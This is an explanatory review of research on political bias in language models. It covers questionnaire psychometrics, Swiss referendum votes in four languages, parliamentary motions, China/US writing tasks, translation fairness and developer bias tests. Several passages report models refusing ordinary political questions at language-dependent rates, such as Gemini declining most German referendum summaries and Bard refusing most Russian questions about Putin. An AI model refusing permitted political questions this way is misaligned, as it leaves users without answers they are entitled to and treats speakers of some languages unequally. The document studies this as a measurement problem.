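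Surveys of people can have too few questions in common. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) covers political attitudes in 155 countries and reports a failed attempt to test invariance across survey programmes. No question appeared in all the programmes, and the most widely shared one, on whether to admit immigrants, appeared in only five. Researchers who study models can put every question to every model in every language, which gives them plenty of shared questions, but they have few respondents.

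### Repeated answers from one model

One way to get more respondents is to give a model the questionnaire many times and treat each run as a separate respondent. The latent variable would then be whatever makes the model answer further to the left in some runs than in others.

In the design of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, there is no such variable. They sent each statement as a separate request, so the random draw behind the answer on taxes had no influence on the answer on trade unions. For two different statements $p$ and $q$ in the same run $r$, the expected covariance is

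$$\text{Cov}(y_{pr}, y_{qr}) = 0$$

A factor analysis of a thousand such runs would reveal no common dimension, even if the model gave left-leaning answers to nearly every statement. Running each model four times makes the averages more precise, but the sample size is still five respondents, not 20.

Models' answers may hardly vary, leaving little to analyse. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the BFI-2, a 60-item personality questionnaire. Without an assigned role, the two GPT models gave the same answer to most items every time, even when the researchers raised the setting that controls randomness.

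To create variation, the researchers fixed the answer to the first item at one of the five options and had the model answer the other 59 in the same conversation. The answers could then vary together, but the latent variable would partly reflect the model's tendency to stay consistent with a first answer it had not generated. A political questionnaire in a single conversation would have the same problem, since an early answer on taxes could influence later ones.

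### Different models as respondents

If each model counts as one respondent, the latent variable is the main way models differ. This could be their left-right position, but it could also be their readiness to agree or to express an opinion at all.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, emotions, values and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for the combination of scores that varied most between models. This first component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance, and the second for 12.0 percent. Although the questionnaires were designed to measure different things, 32 of the 45 scores correlated with the first component at more than 0.5 in absolute value.

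The component seems to reflect how readily a model attributes experiences to itself. Models disagreed less about some items when the prompt told them to answer as a typical human, and a score based on those items correlated at 0.86 with the component. Three psychology students rated the items without seeing any answers. Models with higher scores on the component agreed more with items rated as being about inner life and less with items rated as socially desirable. But six rated properties together explained only 22.1 percent of the variation in how items related to the component.

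The 47.1 percent figure is for questionnaire scores, and individual answers may share less. Plisiecki and colleagues weighted each questionnaire's items by how strongly those items reflected the main difference between models on that questionnaire. This weighting makes a shared response habit more visible than the official scoring keys would.

A political test could have the same problem as these questionnaires, which were not chosen to measure left-right position. For example, the Political Compass includes a statement about racial superiority, and agreeing with it is socially undesirable as well as right-wing. If models differ mainly in how strictly they avoid undesirable answers, a factor analysis of their political answers would show a strong common dimension that a researcher could easily mistake for ideology.

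Researchers can also create the missing differences by training models. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) come closest to a structural test of political items in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* They trained a left-wing and a right-wing version of both GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, and kept the two originals for comparison. All six models replied freely, 105 times each, to 105 statements about American economic and social issues. Another model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or a refusal to take a stance.

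Wachter and colleagues fitted an item response model to the resulting 630 sets of answers, following a rule of thumb of at least five respondents per item. But the answers came from only six models, and repeated replies from one model do not count as independent respondents. The latent variable is essentially the contrast between the left-trained and right-trained versions, and the researchers acknowledge that their scale is relative to the models they trained.

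The original GPT-3.5 took no stance in 92.55 percent of its replies and the original Llama in 55.02 percent, compared with 0.42 to 12.56 percent for the trained versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less biased than earlier studies claimed. Their data show that these models often take no stance when free to do so, but the data are weak evidence about whether the models lean left or right. GPT-3.5's left-right score is based on about eight of the 105 statements per run. Each original model scored between its two trained versions, which would indicate neutrality only if the training had moved both versions equally far from the centre.

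The study used only American English. It mentions that item response theory can detect differential item functioning between families of models, but its main results do not include a test for this.

### Item parameters in translated exams

Individual items can be tested with about 100 models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) analysed two sets of translated exam questions: 250 maths problems in 11 languages, answered by 102 models, and 400 general knowledge questions in seven languages, answered by 103 models. The researchers estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination separately in every language and compared the results.

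Between pairs of languages, item difficulties (the counterpart of intercepts) correlated at about 0.5 on average, and item discriminations (the counterpart of loadings) at only about 0.1. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, because estimates from two halves of the sample agreed well within a language.

Dhar and colleagues then tested for differential item functioning relative to English. They used the quarter of the items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors. In the average language, 48.3 percent of the remaining maths problems and 31.8 percent of the remaining knowledge questions differed significantly in difficulty from the English versions. The choice of anchors assumes that the most stable items are unbiased, so a translation effect common to all of them would count as a difference in the models' ability.

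It is not known whether political statements behave in the same way. If they did, metric invariance would fail, and even the distances between models would not be comparable across languages. Item difficulty was more stable across languages in science and medicine (average correlation 0.59) than in business, the humanities and the social sciences (0.49). This suggests that difficulty is less stable for culturally specific material, but the finding may not extend to political statements, which, unlike exam questions, have no correct answers.

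Political positions are also harder to study than abilities because models differ less in them. Most models fall in the same quadrant of the Political Compass. When respondents barely differ on a construct, most of the variation in their answers is noise, which makes the factor loadings hard to estimate.

It is also unclear what population a sample of models represents. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which derive from a few pre-trained ones. Suppose a sample contains 100 models from five families of 20, and answers within a family correlate at 0.5. By the usual formula for clustered samples, these models give about as much information about an average as 10 independent models would (100 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 9.5).

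### Nine models in Chinese and English

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. Two of the questionnaires relate to politics. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and a social dominance scale measures support for hierarchy between groups. Nine models are too few for a factor model of 157 items, so the researchers compared score profiles instead.

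In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on loyalty, authority, purity and dominance and lower on fairness. These scores alone don't show that the models are more conservative in Chinese, even though American conservatives usually give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity than liberals do.

Missing answers make that conclusion unreliable. Even after five attempts per item, the models gave no valid answer to 17.2 percent of the items in English and 9.5 percent in Chinese. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34.1 percent in English and 6.5 percent in Chinese. Across both languages, about 27 percent of the answers on loyalty and 22 percent on purity were missing. Each score is the average of only the items the model answered, so the English and Chinese scores for loyalty can be based on different questions. This problem affects the shift in social dominance less, because at most about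 3 percent of those answers were missing.

The models' answers kept recognisable patterns across languages. A classifier trained on answers in one language identified which model had given answers in the other with up to 78 percent accuracy, compared with 11 percent by chance. This is not evidence of invariance, because the classifier could also use the pattern of missing answers, and a model can be recognisable even if its scores change between languages. Shao and colleagues advise against assuming that translated questionnaires are equivalent.

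### One model in many roles

Researchers can also put a description of a person, called a persona, before the questionnaire and treat each persona as a respondent, which gives them as many respondents as they want. But the latent variable then represents the position of the person described, as the model portrays it. If a model agrees with nationalisation in the role of a miner and rejects it in the role of a banker, the loadings reflect what it has learned about miners and bankers. These answers don't show where the model falls on the scale when users assign it no role.

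Sühr and colleagues' personality study used 100 personas, such as a vegan who practises yoga daily and works in marketing. The table shows how well three factor models fitted the answers, as measured by the CFI. The researchers required a CFI of at least 0.95. The ranges cover both answers given in one conversation and answers to separate requests.

| Respondents | One dimension per trait | Three facets per trait | All five traits together |
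|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.29–0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.39 | 0.24–0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.53–0.58 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

No factor model fitted any language model's answers, so the invariance test ended before the configural level and Sühr and colleagues could not compare loadings between groups.

Low CFI values alone do not show that models differ from people, because the human data also miss the threshold and the human figure for all five traits comes from a different questionnaire. The stronger evidence is that dividing each trait into facets improved the fit for people but worsened it for GPT-4. When the researchers added a factor for the general tendency to agree, the human data came close to the threshold, but the software found no solution for any language model. A sample of 100 is small for 60 items, which can lower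 the CFI, and a persona's job and hobbies are weak evidence of how anxious that person is. Newer models may also do better than these three, which date from 2023.

Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability that rises when the items of a scale correlate, was as high as 0.94 for Llama 2, even though the factor model did not fit. A high alpha on a political test would likewise not show that the items measure one dimension.

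In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared newer models with real people. They had 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answer a Lithuanian workplace survey in the role of 100 of its 263 participants. For each participant, the models received 11 facts, such as age, education and job. The table shows how closely the models' loadings resembled the human ones on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers shuffled the items to find out how much resemblance would arise by chance.

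| Questionnaire | Resemblance to human loadings | Resemblance by chance | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

For work performance, seven other models produced no valid solution. On the two questionnaires with resemblances of 0.77 and 0.80, about half of the models did no better than chance, as measured by shuffled items, so those values are less impressive than they look.

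The models also made people look too consistent. On all four questionnaires, a single general factor explained more of the shared variation than it did among the real employees, on average by 8 to 12 percentage points. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried to check invariance but left the check out of their scores because the factor models did not converge reliably.

The survey was also repeated in English for 30 of the personas. Most items had five answer options and some had seven. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between the languages, compared with 0.05 points between two runs in the same language. The personas and answer options were translated along with the questions, so the difference cannot be attributed to the questions alone.

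If models exaggerate consistency in politics too, a model simulating voters will link economic and cultural views more closely than real voters do, especially in post-communist countries, where the link is often reversed. A model that applied the American combination of opinions to every country could produce equal loadings in English and Bulgarian. The questionnaire would then pass the invariance test because the model did not reproduce the differences between the countries, whereas it might fail with a model that simulated Bulgarian voters accurately.

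Personas are more suitable when the researcher wants to use what a model has learned about human politics. For example, *What Societies Are Polarized About* used language-model personas to determine the political direction of each survey question before analyzing the human answers.

A model's questionnaire answers under an assigned persona may not predict what it writes under that persona. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested eight open models on values and personality. Assigning a demographic persona shifted the models' questionnaire answers in the same direction as among real people, but did not similarly shift the probabilities they gave to different replies to real users' queries.

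One reason may be that questionnaire items reveal what they measure. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make this less obvious, the models answered less consistently. A statement such as "the rich are too highly taxed" is at least as transparent as the original items, so a model playing a socialist can easily give the expected answer.

### Abandoning human tests or revalidating them

Sühr and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that researchers should stop using tests designed for humans to evaluate AI. They compare this to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a number although the robot has no pulse. Test designers choose and weight items using answers from a particular human population, so a score from outside that population has no established meaning. Sühr and colleagues want new tests based on how models differ. They still accept benchmarks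 for ranking models, as long as nobody treats the scores as measurements of a human trait.

Lin (2027) takes a more permissive view in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. Lin treats validity as a property of an interpretation rather than of a questionnaire, so a test designed for people can be adequate for one claim about a model and inadequate for another. Using a model to classify text may require only accuracy and reliability. Researchers who describe a model in psychological terms also need evidence that the score reflects the construct. Those who use a model as a stand-in for people need to show that it reproduces human answers under different prompts and tasks.

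Sühr and colleagues disagree with Lin less in practice than it seems. They object mainly to using human tests without validation, and Lin also expects that some human constructs will need new definitions for models.

The case for abandoning tests designed for humans is stronger for personality than for politics, because anxiety presupposes feelings, whereas a text can contain an argument for lower taxes regardless of what produced it. A model's answer to a political statement is therefore informative as a sample of its output. But adding up 18 such answers to score an economic position requires evidence that the answers measure the same thing, and the structural studies give little reason to assume that they do.

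Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence without a large population of models. Lin cites the principle that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and if changes in it cause changes in the score. Researchers can test part of this directly because they can retrain a model, which they cannot do with a person.

A valid political test should respond to political training and stay nearly unchanged after neutral training. In an earlier experiment by Weeber and colleagues, political training moved models' answers as intended, but in an earlier study by Kamal and colleagues, training on neutral text shifted Political Compass scores about as often as training on political text did.

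## Evidence from votes, writing tasks and chatbots in use

Some researchers have replaced questionnaires with tasks closer to real politics or everyday use, such as voting in a referendum, drafting a letter or translating a speech. Results from these tasks support the questionnaire results only if models lean left in both, and they support general claims about a model only if the lean holds across languages.

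### Swiss referenda in four languages

Switzerland votes on the same proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so a researcher can change the prompt language while the country stays the same. Barmettler asked nine models to answer yes or no to 48 federal referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. The Swiss government explains each proposal in a booklet published in all four languages, so nobody had to translate the texts for the test. The main results come from prompts that contained only the booklet's summary, and they exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused to answer 98 percent of these prompts in German.

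| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
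| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

Mistral refused 42 percent of the prompts in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Its 82 percent approval rate there rests on about 28 answers, 23 of them yes. Counting every refusal as a no would lower the rate to 48 percent, and counting every refusal as a yes would raise it to 90 percent. Both figures are far above its 17 percent in German, so the shift is real even though its size is uncertain. Barmettler ignores refusals when calculating consistency, which inflates Mistral's 50 percent, because additional answers could only lower that score or leave it unchanged.

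The consistency figures also depend on how often a model approves proposals. Grok rejected nearly all of them, so even if its answers in the four languages were unrelated, they would all match on about 61 percent of the proposals. The corresponding figure for GPT-5.4, which approved about half, is 13 percent. Grok's 83.3 percent is therefore weaker evidence of consistency across languages than the same figure for Qwen.

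Llama's inconsistency comes almost entirely from Italian. It approved 94 percent of the proposals in Italian and 54 percent in French, so its answers had to differ on at least about 40 percent of them. Its consistency therefore could not exceed about 60 percent, and it was 58.3 percent. Barmettler counts 23 proposals on which a yes is progressive and 17 on which it is conservative. Llama approved 45 of the 48 proposals in Italian, so it must have approved at least 20 of the progressive ones and 14 of the conservative ones. It seems to say yes more readily in Italian whatever the proposal, which is a difference in response style rather than politics.

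GPT-5.4 may have been consistent across languages because it learned the referendum results during training, rather than because it has stable opinions. Its German answers matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referenda. A model that had learned the results could repeat them in any language, and the prompts made this easier because the title and date of each vote were always in German. Barmettler compared referenda held before and after the models' release dates and found no significant difference in how often the models matched the result. But the two models he describes, Command A and Llama, had only eight later referenda each, and the comparison does not show whether GPT-5.4 had learned the results.

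German-speaking and French-speaking cantons often vote differently, especially on European integration, welfare and the military. Barmettler tested whether the models' answers in German and French differed on the same proposals, and in the same direction, as the cantons' votes. The correlation was -0.23, with a p-value of 0.11. With 48 referenda, the test had only about a 55 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so the lack of a significant result is, on its own, weak evidence that there is no link. The 95 percent interval is more informative. It runs from roughly -0.49 to 0.07, which suggests that any positive correlation is small. The result mostly reflects the less consistent models, because GPT-5.4 changed its answer between German and French on only one proposal.

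### Left on a questionnaire, centrist in a referendum

Barmettler also gave models the questionnaire from Smartvote, Switzerland's main voting advice application, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the 200-seat National Council. He queried 72 models and kept 66. The questionnaire has 75 questions, of which he used the 67 that ask for a position and not for a budget allocation. The four answers, from yes to no, count as 100, 75, 25 and 0, and agreement is

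$$A = 100\left(1 - \frac{\overline{(a - p)^2}}{100^2}\right)$$

where $a$ is the model's answer, $p$ is the politician's and the bar denotes an average over questions and party members. If the politician answers 100, a model that answers 75 scores about 94 on that question, and a model that answers 25 scores about 44. A refusal counts as 50, which earns at least 75 points with any politician.

All 66 models fell in a narrow region to the left of the parliamentary average. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Chinese models did not differ significantly from Western ones, nor open models from closed ones. These findings match the usual questionnaire result, but Barmettler ran Smartvote only in German.

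For the referenda, he compared the models' German votes with the parties' official recommendations. The eight models now agreed most with parties near the centre. The correlation between a party's left-to-right position and a model's agreement with it averaged -0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referenda. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, compared with 6 for the centre-right FDP. Some of this drop comes from replacing four answer options with two, but that alone would not change which parties a model agrees with most.

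Barmettler favors the explanation that the models support progressive principles in the abstract but are less likely to support concrete proposals with costs. However, the two tests differ less in concreteness than this suggests. One Smartvote question is about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, which is as concrete as many referenda. The Smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against, which the referendum summaries did not.

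The models' tendency to reject proposals of any kind explains part of the shift. In German, Grok rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78 percent and 88 percent respectively. Left-wing parties in Switzerland recommend a yes more often than others, so a model that rejects nearly everything will disagree with them more often than with other parties, regardless of its political leaning.

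Memorised results could explain another part. A model that always picks the winning side in referendums agrees with each party exactly as often as that party wins, and Switzerland's centrist parties win more often than its left-wing ones. Remembering the outcomes would therefore determine which parties a model agrees with, although Barmettler argues that it would not. GPT-5.4 picked the winning side in all but one vote.

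The shift is therefore good evidence that the two tests give different results, and weaker evidence that the models are centrists in practice. Barmettler also reports that a model's position on Smartvote did not predict its direction in the referenda. With eight models, the correlation of -0.25 has a 95 percent interval of roughly -0.8 to 0.6, which is too wide to tell whether position and direction are related.

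### Votes on parliamentary motions

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* uses many more decisions, with 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. The researchers removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and kept only the clauses that propose an action. They asked models to vote for or against each motion in the parliament's language. The models were small or old, such as Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and included one specialised in Norwegian and one in Spanish.

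To put models and parties on one map, the researchers linked the parties' votes to their scores in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. They did this separately for each country:

1. They made a table with a row for each party and a column for each motion, and entered +1 for a vote in favour and -1 for a vote against.
2. They added each party's expert scores on the economic and social-cultural scales.
3. A method called partial least squares regression gave each motion a weight. A motion gets a large weight if parties with high and low expert scores voted differently on it.
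4. The regression converted each party's weighted sum of votes into a predicted expert score.
5. The researchers applied the same weights and the same conversion to the models' votes.

In its simplest form, with one scale and one weighted sum, the calculation is

$$w_m \propto \sum_j (x_{jm} - \bar x_m)(y_j - \bar y), \qquad t_j = \sum_m w_m (x_{jm} - \bar x_m), \qquad \hat y_j = \bar y + b\,t_j$$

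where $x_{jm}$ is party $j$'s vote on motion $m$, $y_j$ is its expert score, $w_m$ is the weight of the motion, $t_j$ is the weighted sum and $b$ is the slope of the regression. For a language model, $x_{jm}$ is the model's own vote, and no expert score is needed.

The researchers tested the method by leaving out one party at a time and predicting its position from the others. The predictions, based on votes alone, explained 81 to 97 percent of the variance in the expert scores. This shows that the method works for parties, whose members coordinate their votes along familiar lines, but not that it works for a model, which may vote along different lines or partly at random.

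Random votes pull a model towards the middle of the map. Suppose a party is at 1 on the social-cultural scale, the average party is at 5, and the parties split evenly on the motions that carry weight. If a model votes with that party on a share $a$ of these motions and against it on the rest, its expected position is

$$5 + (2a - 1)(1 - 5)$$

The model appears at 3.4 with 70 percent agreement and at 4.2 with 60 percent. It would look moderate even though it agrees with the most progressive party more than half the time.

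This may explain an odd result from the Netherlands. The models agreed most with left-wing and green parties, but the map placed the models at about 5 to 6 on the social-cultural scale, near the Christian Democrats, while most of the progressive parties were at about 1 to 2. Several of the smaller models gave nearly equal probabilities to "for" and "against" on many motions, as would be expected if their votes were partly random.

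Comparing countries requires further assumptions. A score of 5 from Dutch experts has to mean the same as a 5 from Spanish experts, which is more plausible for economics than for cultural issues. Party votes must also reflect ideology to the same degree in each parliament, although governing parties often reject opposition motions whatever their content. The models appeared slightly further right in Spain than in the other two countries. The cause could be the Spanish language, the Spanish motions, the expert scores or the option to abstain, which only the Spanish prompts offered. The design cannot separate the effects of language and country because the two change together.

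Its broad result matches those from the questionnaires. In all three countries, the models voted more often with left-wing, green and social democratic parties than with conservative and far-right ones. Rewording the prompts in Dutch and Norwegian did not change this pattern.

### A check for models that say yes too often

A tendency to approve proposals could produce the same pattern if left-wing parties support more motions than right-wing ones do. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) had already shown how to check for this in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. They collected 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries and simulated a model that agrees with everything. This simulated model matched left-wing and centrist parties more often than right-wing ones because right-wing parties had rejected more of the statements. Ceron and colleagues therefore analysed agreement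 and disagreement separately. The six real models sided more with left-wing than with right-wing parties in both cases, so a tendency to agree was not the cause. The parliamentary study's main results do not include this check.

Ceron and colleagues also introduced the reliability tests that Weeber and colleagues later applied in five languages. When the researchers negated a statement, the best models reversed their answers much less reliably than a small group of students (kappa of -0.36 versus -0.69; lower values mean more consistent reversal).

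Among the statements that passed all the tests, the larger models favoured environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order, which is usually a right-wing position. They had no clear stance on migration. A single left-right score would hide this mixture. The test used English translations of all the statements because the developers had not trained these models to follow instructions in the original languages. It therefore covers seven countries' disputes in one language, the reverse of the Swiss design.

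### Writing about China and the United States

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) uses a writing test that varies language and country independently. Lim and Röttger took 30 issues concerning the United States from Chinese news and 30 concerning China from American news. They put each issue into 100 templates based on real users' requests, such as requests for a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. With three framings and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts. They translated the issues and templates by hand.

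Four models answered every prompt. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated each text on a five-point scale from wholly supportive of the issue to wholly critical, with a separate category for refusals. Lim and Röttger compared the judge's ratings with human ratings of 250 texts per language. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese. This similar accuracy makes the judge less likely to create a false difference between the languages, although its errors in one language could still lean towards support or criticism.

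The table gives the percentage of supportive texts minus the percentage of critical ones, calculated from the published results.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | -22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | -27.8 | -10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | -18.0 | +23.2 | -5.5 | -13.6 |
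| Qwen3 | -14.3 | +28.2 | -5.8 | -16.1 |

All four models wrote more favourably about issues concerning China in Chinese than in English. On President Xi Jinping's approach to governance, for example, GPT-4o mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese. The balance rose by 17 to 43 points on Chinese issues. On American issues, which serve as a control, it rose by at most 7 points for the two American models and fell for the two Chinese ones. A general tendency to write more positively in Chinese would have raised the balance by about the same amount on both sets of issues.

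Lim and Röttger conclude that English prompts favour the United States and Chinese prompts favour China. The claim about Chinese prompts is well supported. The claim about English prompts holds for many individual issues, such as American policy on Taiwan, but not for the totals of the two American models, which wrote more positively about American issues in Chinese than in English. Support for an issue also does not necessarily mean support for the country it is grouped under. The American set includes closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a text in favour of that is not pro-American.

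Averaged over all issues, the prompt language changed the distribution of ratings slightly more than the model's country of origin did (0.066 compared with 0.056 on a measure of the difference between two distributions). This comparison rests on only two models from each country. Origin mattered more on several American issues, including economic policy. By contrast, Barmettler found no difference between Chinese and Western models on Swiss policy. A model's origin may matter mainly on questions about its own country or that country's rivals.

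These results cannot confirm or contradict the left-wing lean, because attitudes to China and the United States do not correspond to left and right. They show that the same request made in two languages can produce politically different texts. The writing test avoided several weaknesses of the questionnaires, since the models did not have to choose from a list of options and the judge worked about equally well in both languages.

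### Translating speeches from the European Parliament

A model can also treat parties differently without stating any opinion. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) tested whether models translate some parties' speeches better than others. They built a dataset of European Parliament speeches from 2009 to 2011 with human translations in 21 languages. Five models translated 23,386 sentences from 2011 in all 420 directions between these languages.

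Translation scores are not comparable between languages, so Lerner and Yvon ranked the eight political groups within each language pair. The best-translated group received seven points and the worst received none. If a model translated all groups equally well, each would average 3.5 points. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, on two measures of quality. sBLEU counts the words and phrases that the model's translation shares with the human one, and COMET is a trained model that estimates translation quality.

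| Political group, roughly from left to right | sBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| United Left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| Conservatives | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Eurosceptics | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Non-attached members | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The large centre-left, liberal and centre-right groups did best, and the United Left and the non-attached members did worst. This pattern held for all five models and across most languages, but it doesn't resemble the left-wing lean in the questionnaires. The Greens' position depends heavily on the measure.

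Rank-based points also hide how small the differences can be. In one model's translations into English, the average sBLEU score was 41.6 for the Socialists and 39.8 for the United Left. Groups speak about different subjects and in different original languages. Lerner and Yvon found that party still had an effect when they considered either of these factors, but they had no human ratings to confirm the differences in quality.

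A follow-up by the same researchers suggests that the cause lies in the training text. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well ten models predict political texts in 37 languages. Their main measure is perplexity:

$$PPL = 2^{-\frac{1}{L}\log_2 P(t)}$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that the model gives to text $t$, and $L$ is its length in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A lower value means that the text is more predictable. In manifestos from ten languages, every model found social democratic parties easier to predict than nationalist ones. Parties with higher perplexity also tended to get worse translations.

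Perplexity measures familiarity, which need not go with approval. In speeches from the Portuguese parliament, the untuned version of Llama 3.1 70B needed 521 bits on average to encode a text from the Socialist Party and 592 for one from the far-right Chega. But texts from the conservative CDS, at 596, and the left-wing Livre, at 598, were even less predictable. Five of the ten models were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other five were the same models after further training to follow instructions. Perplexities for the same parties correlated at 0.99 between the two versions, so the later training, which companies use to shape a chatbot's behaviour, hardly changed which parties' texts were more familiar.

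If machine translation handles some parties' language worse than others', a machine-translated questionnaire may also distort fringe political statements more than mainstream ones. Neither study tested the translation services that questionnaire researchers used.

### The same sentence about different politicians

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) used a task from media analysis in which a model rates a sentence about a politician as positive, neutral or negative towards that person. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and repeated this for seven models and six languages, which produced nearly 25 million ratings. An unbiased model would give a sentence the same rating whichever politician it named.

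No model did so. On average, the models rated sentences naming left-wing or centrist politicians more positively than those naming right-wing or far-right ones. When Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the politicians with invented people of the same gender, age and country, most of the difference disappeared, so it came mainly from what the models associate with the real politicians. Similarly, when the parliamentary study attributed the same motion to different parties, GPT-4o mini became less likely to support a motion attributed to a right-wing party in all three countries.

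The direction matches the questionnaire results and is the same in all six languages. This design is also less sensitive to translation than a questionnaire because it compares names within one sentence. If the Arabic version of a sentence sounds harsher than the English one, it sounds harsher for every politician, so the harshness cancels out. In the factor model, this means that different intercepts across languages do not bias the comparison.

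The size of the bias is harder to compare across languages. It was larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Models may be fairer in the second group, but a model that understands Arabic less well, or often fails to recognise a politician's name in Arabic, will also produce smaller differences, which would resemble a lower loading. Larger models showed stronger bias than smaller ones from the same family, and their ratings were more alike across languages. Aya Expanse 32B, which its developers trained specifically for multilingual use, showed clear bias in Arabic too. Both results suggest that weaker language skills account for some of the gap. Most of the politicians were people whom Western media often mention, so the test provides little evidence about politicians known mainly in other regions.

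### Refusals that depend on the language

In the Swiss test, whether a model answered could depend on the language and on how much of the booklet it received. Gemini refused 98 percent of the German summaries and 54 percent of the Romansh prompts, but only 13 percent of the prompts when it had the full booklet. Grok, by contrast, refused less than 9 percent of the summaries in every language, but 50 to 73 percent of the longer French prompts and 22 to 27 percent of the longer German ones.

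A single refusal rate would misdescribe either model. Barmettler also excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro from the Smartvote results because it refused 83.6 percent of the questions. A ranking from such a test covers only models that answer enough questions in that format and language.

The largest reported gap is for an older chatbot, Google's Bard, which refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English, according to research by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh that Barmettler cites. A left-right score does not record these refusals, which are mainly what Russian speakers would have noticed.

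In the writing test by Lim and Röttger, refusals were rarer but also uneven. On issues concerning China, the refusal rate rose from 0.5 percent in English to 3.7 percent in Chinese for DeepSeek-V3, and from 1.7 to 5.3 percent for Qwen3. The rates of the two American models hardly changed. These refusals are too few to explain the favourable texts in Chinese. Even if every text Qwen3 refused to write had been critical, its balance would have fallen only from +28.2 to +22.9.

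### The developers' own tests

The bias tests published by OpenAI and Anthropic concern American politics. OpenAI took the topics for its American English prompts from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural disputes such as gender roles. Its models stayed close to OpenAI's standard of objectivity on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and did worse on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. This agrees only loosely with the questionnaire results, because it shows how a model reacts to a slanted user rather than which side it takes by default.

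OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies to real users show signs of political bias. This is a share of all replies, including those that have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 1,000 concerned politics, up to 10 percent of the political replies could be biased and the estimate would still hold. The company did not break the estimate down by language. The grader was GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the models under test.

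Anthropic has reported political bias assessments for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. Its automated test of November 2025 uses thousands of paired prompts. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives an example in which one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, an American health law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens healthcare. A later system card, which Anthropic publishes with each new model, still has sections on political even-handedness and election integrity.

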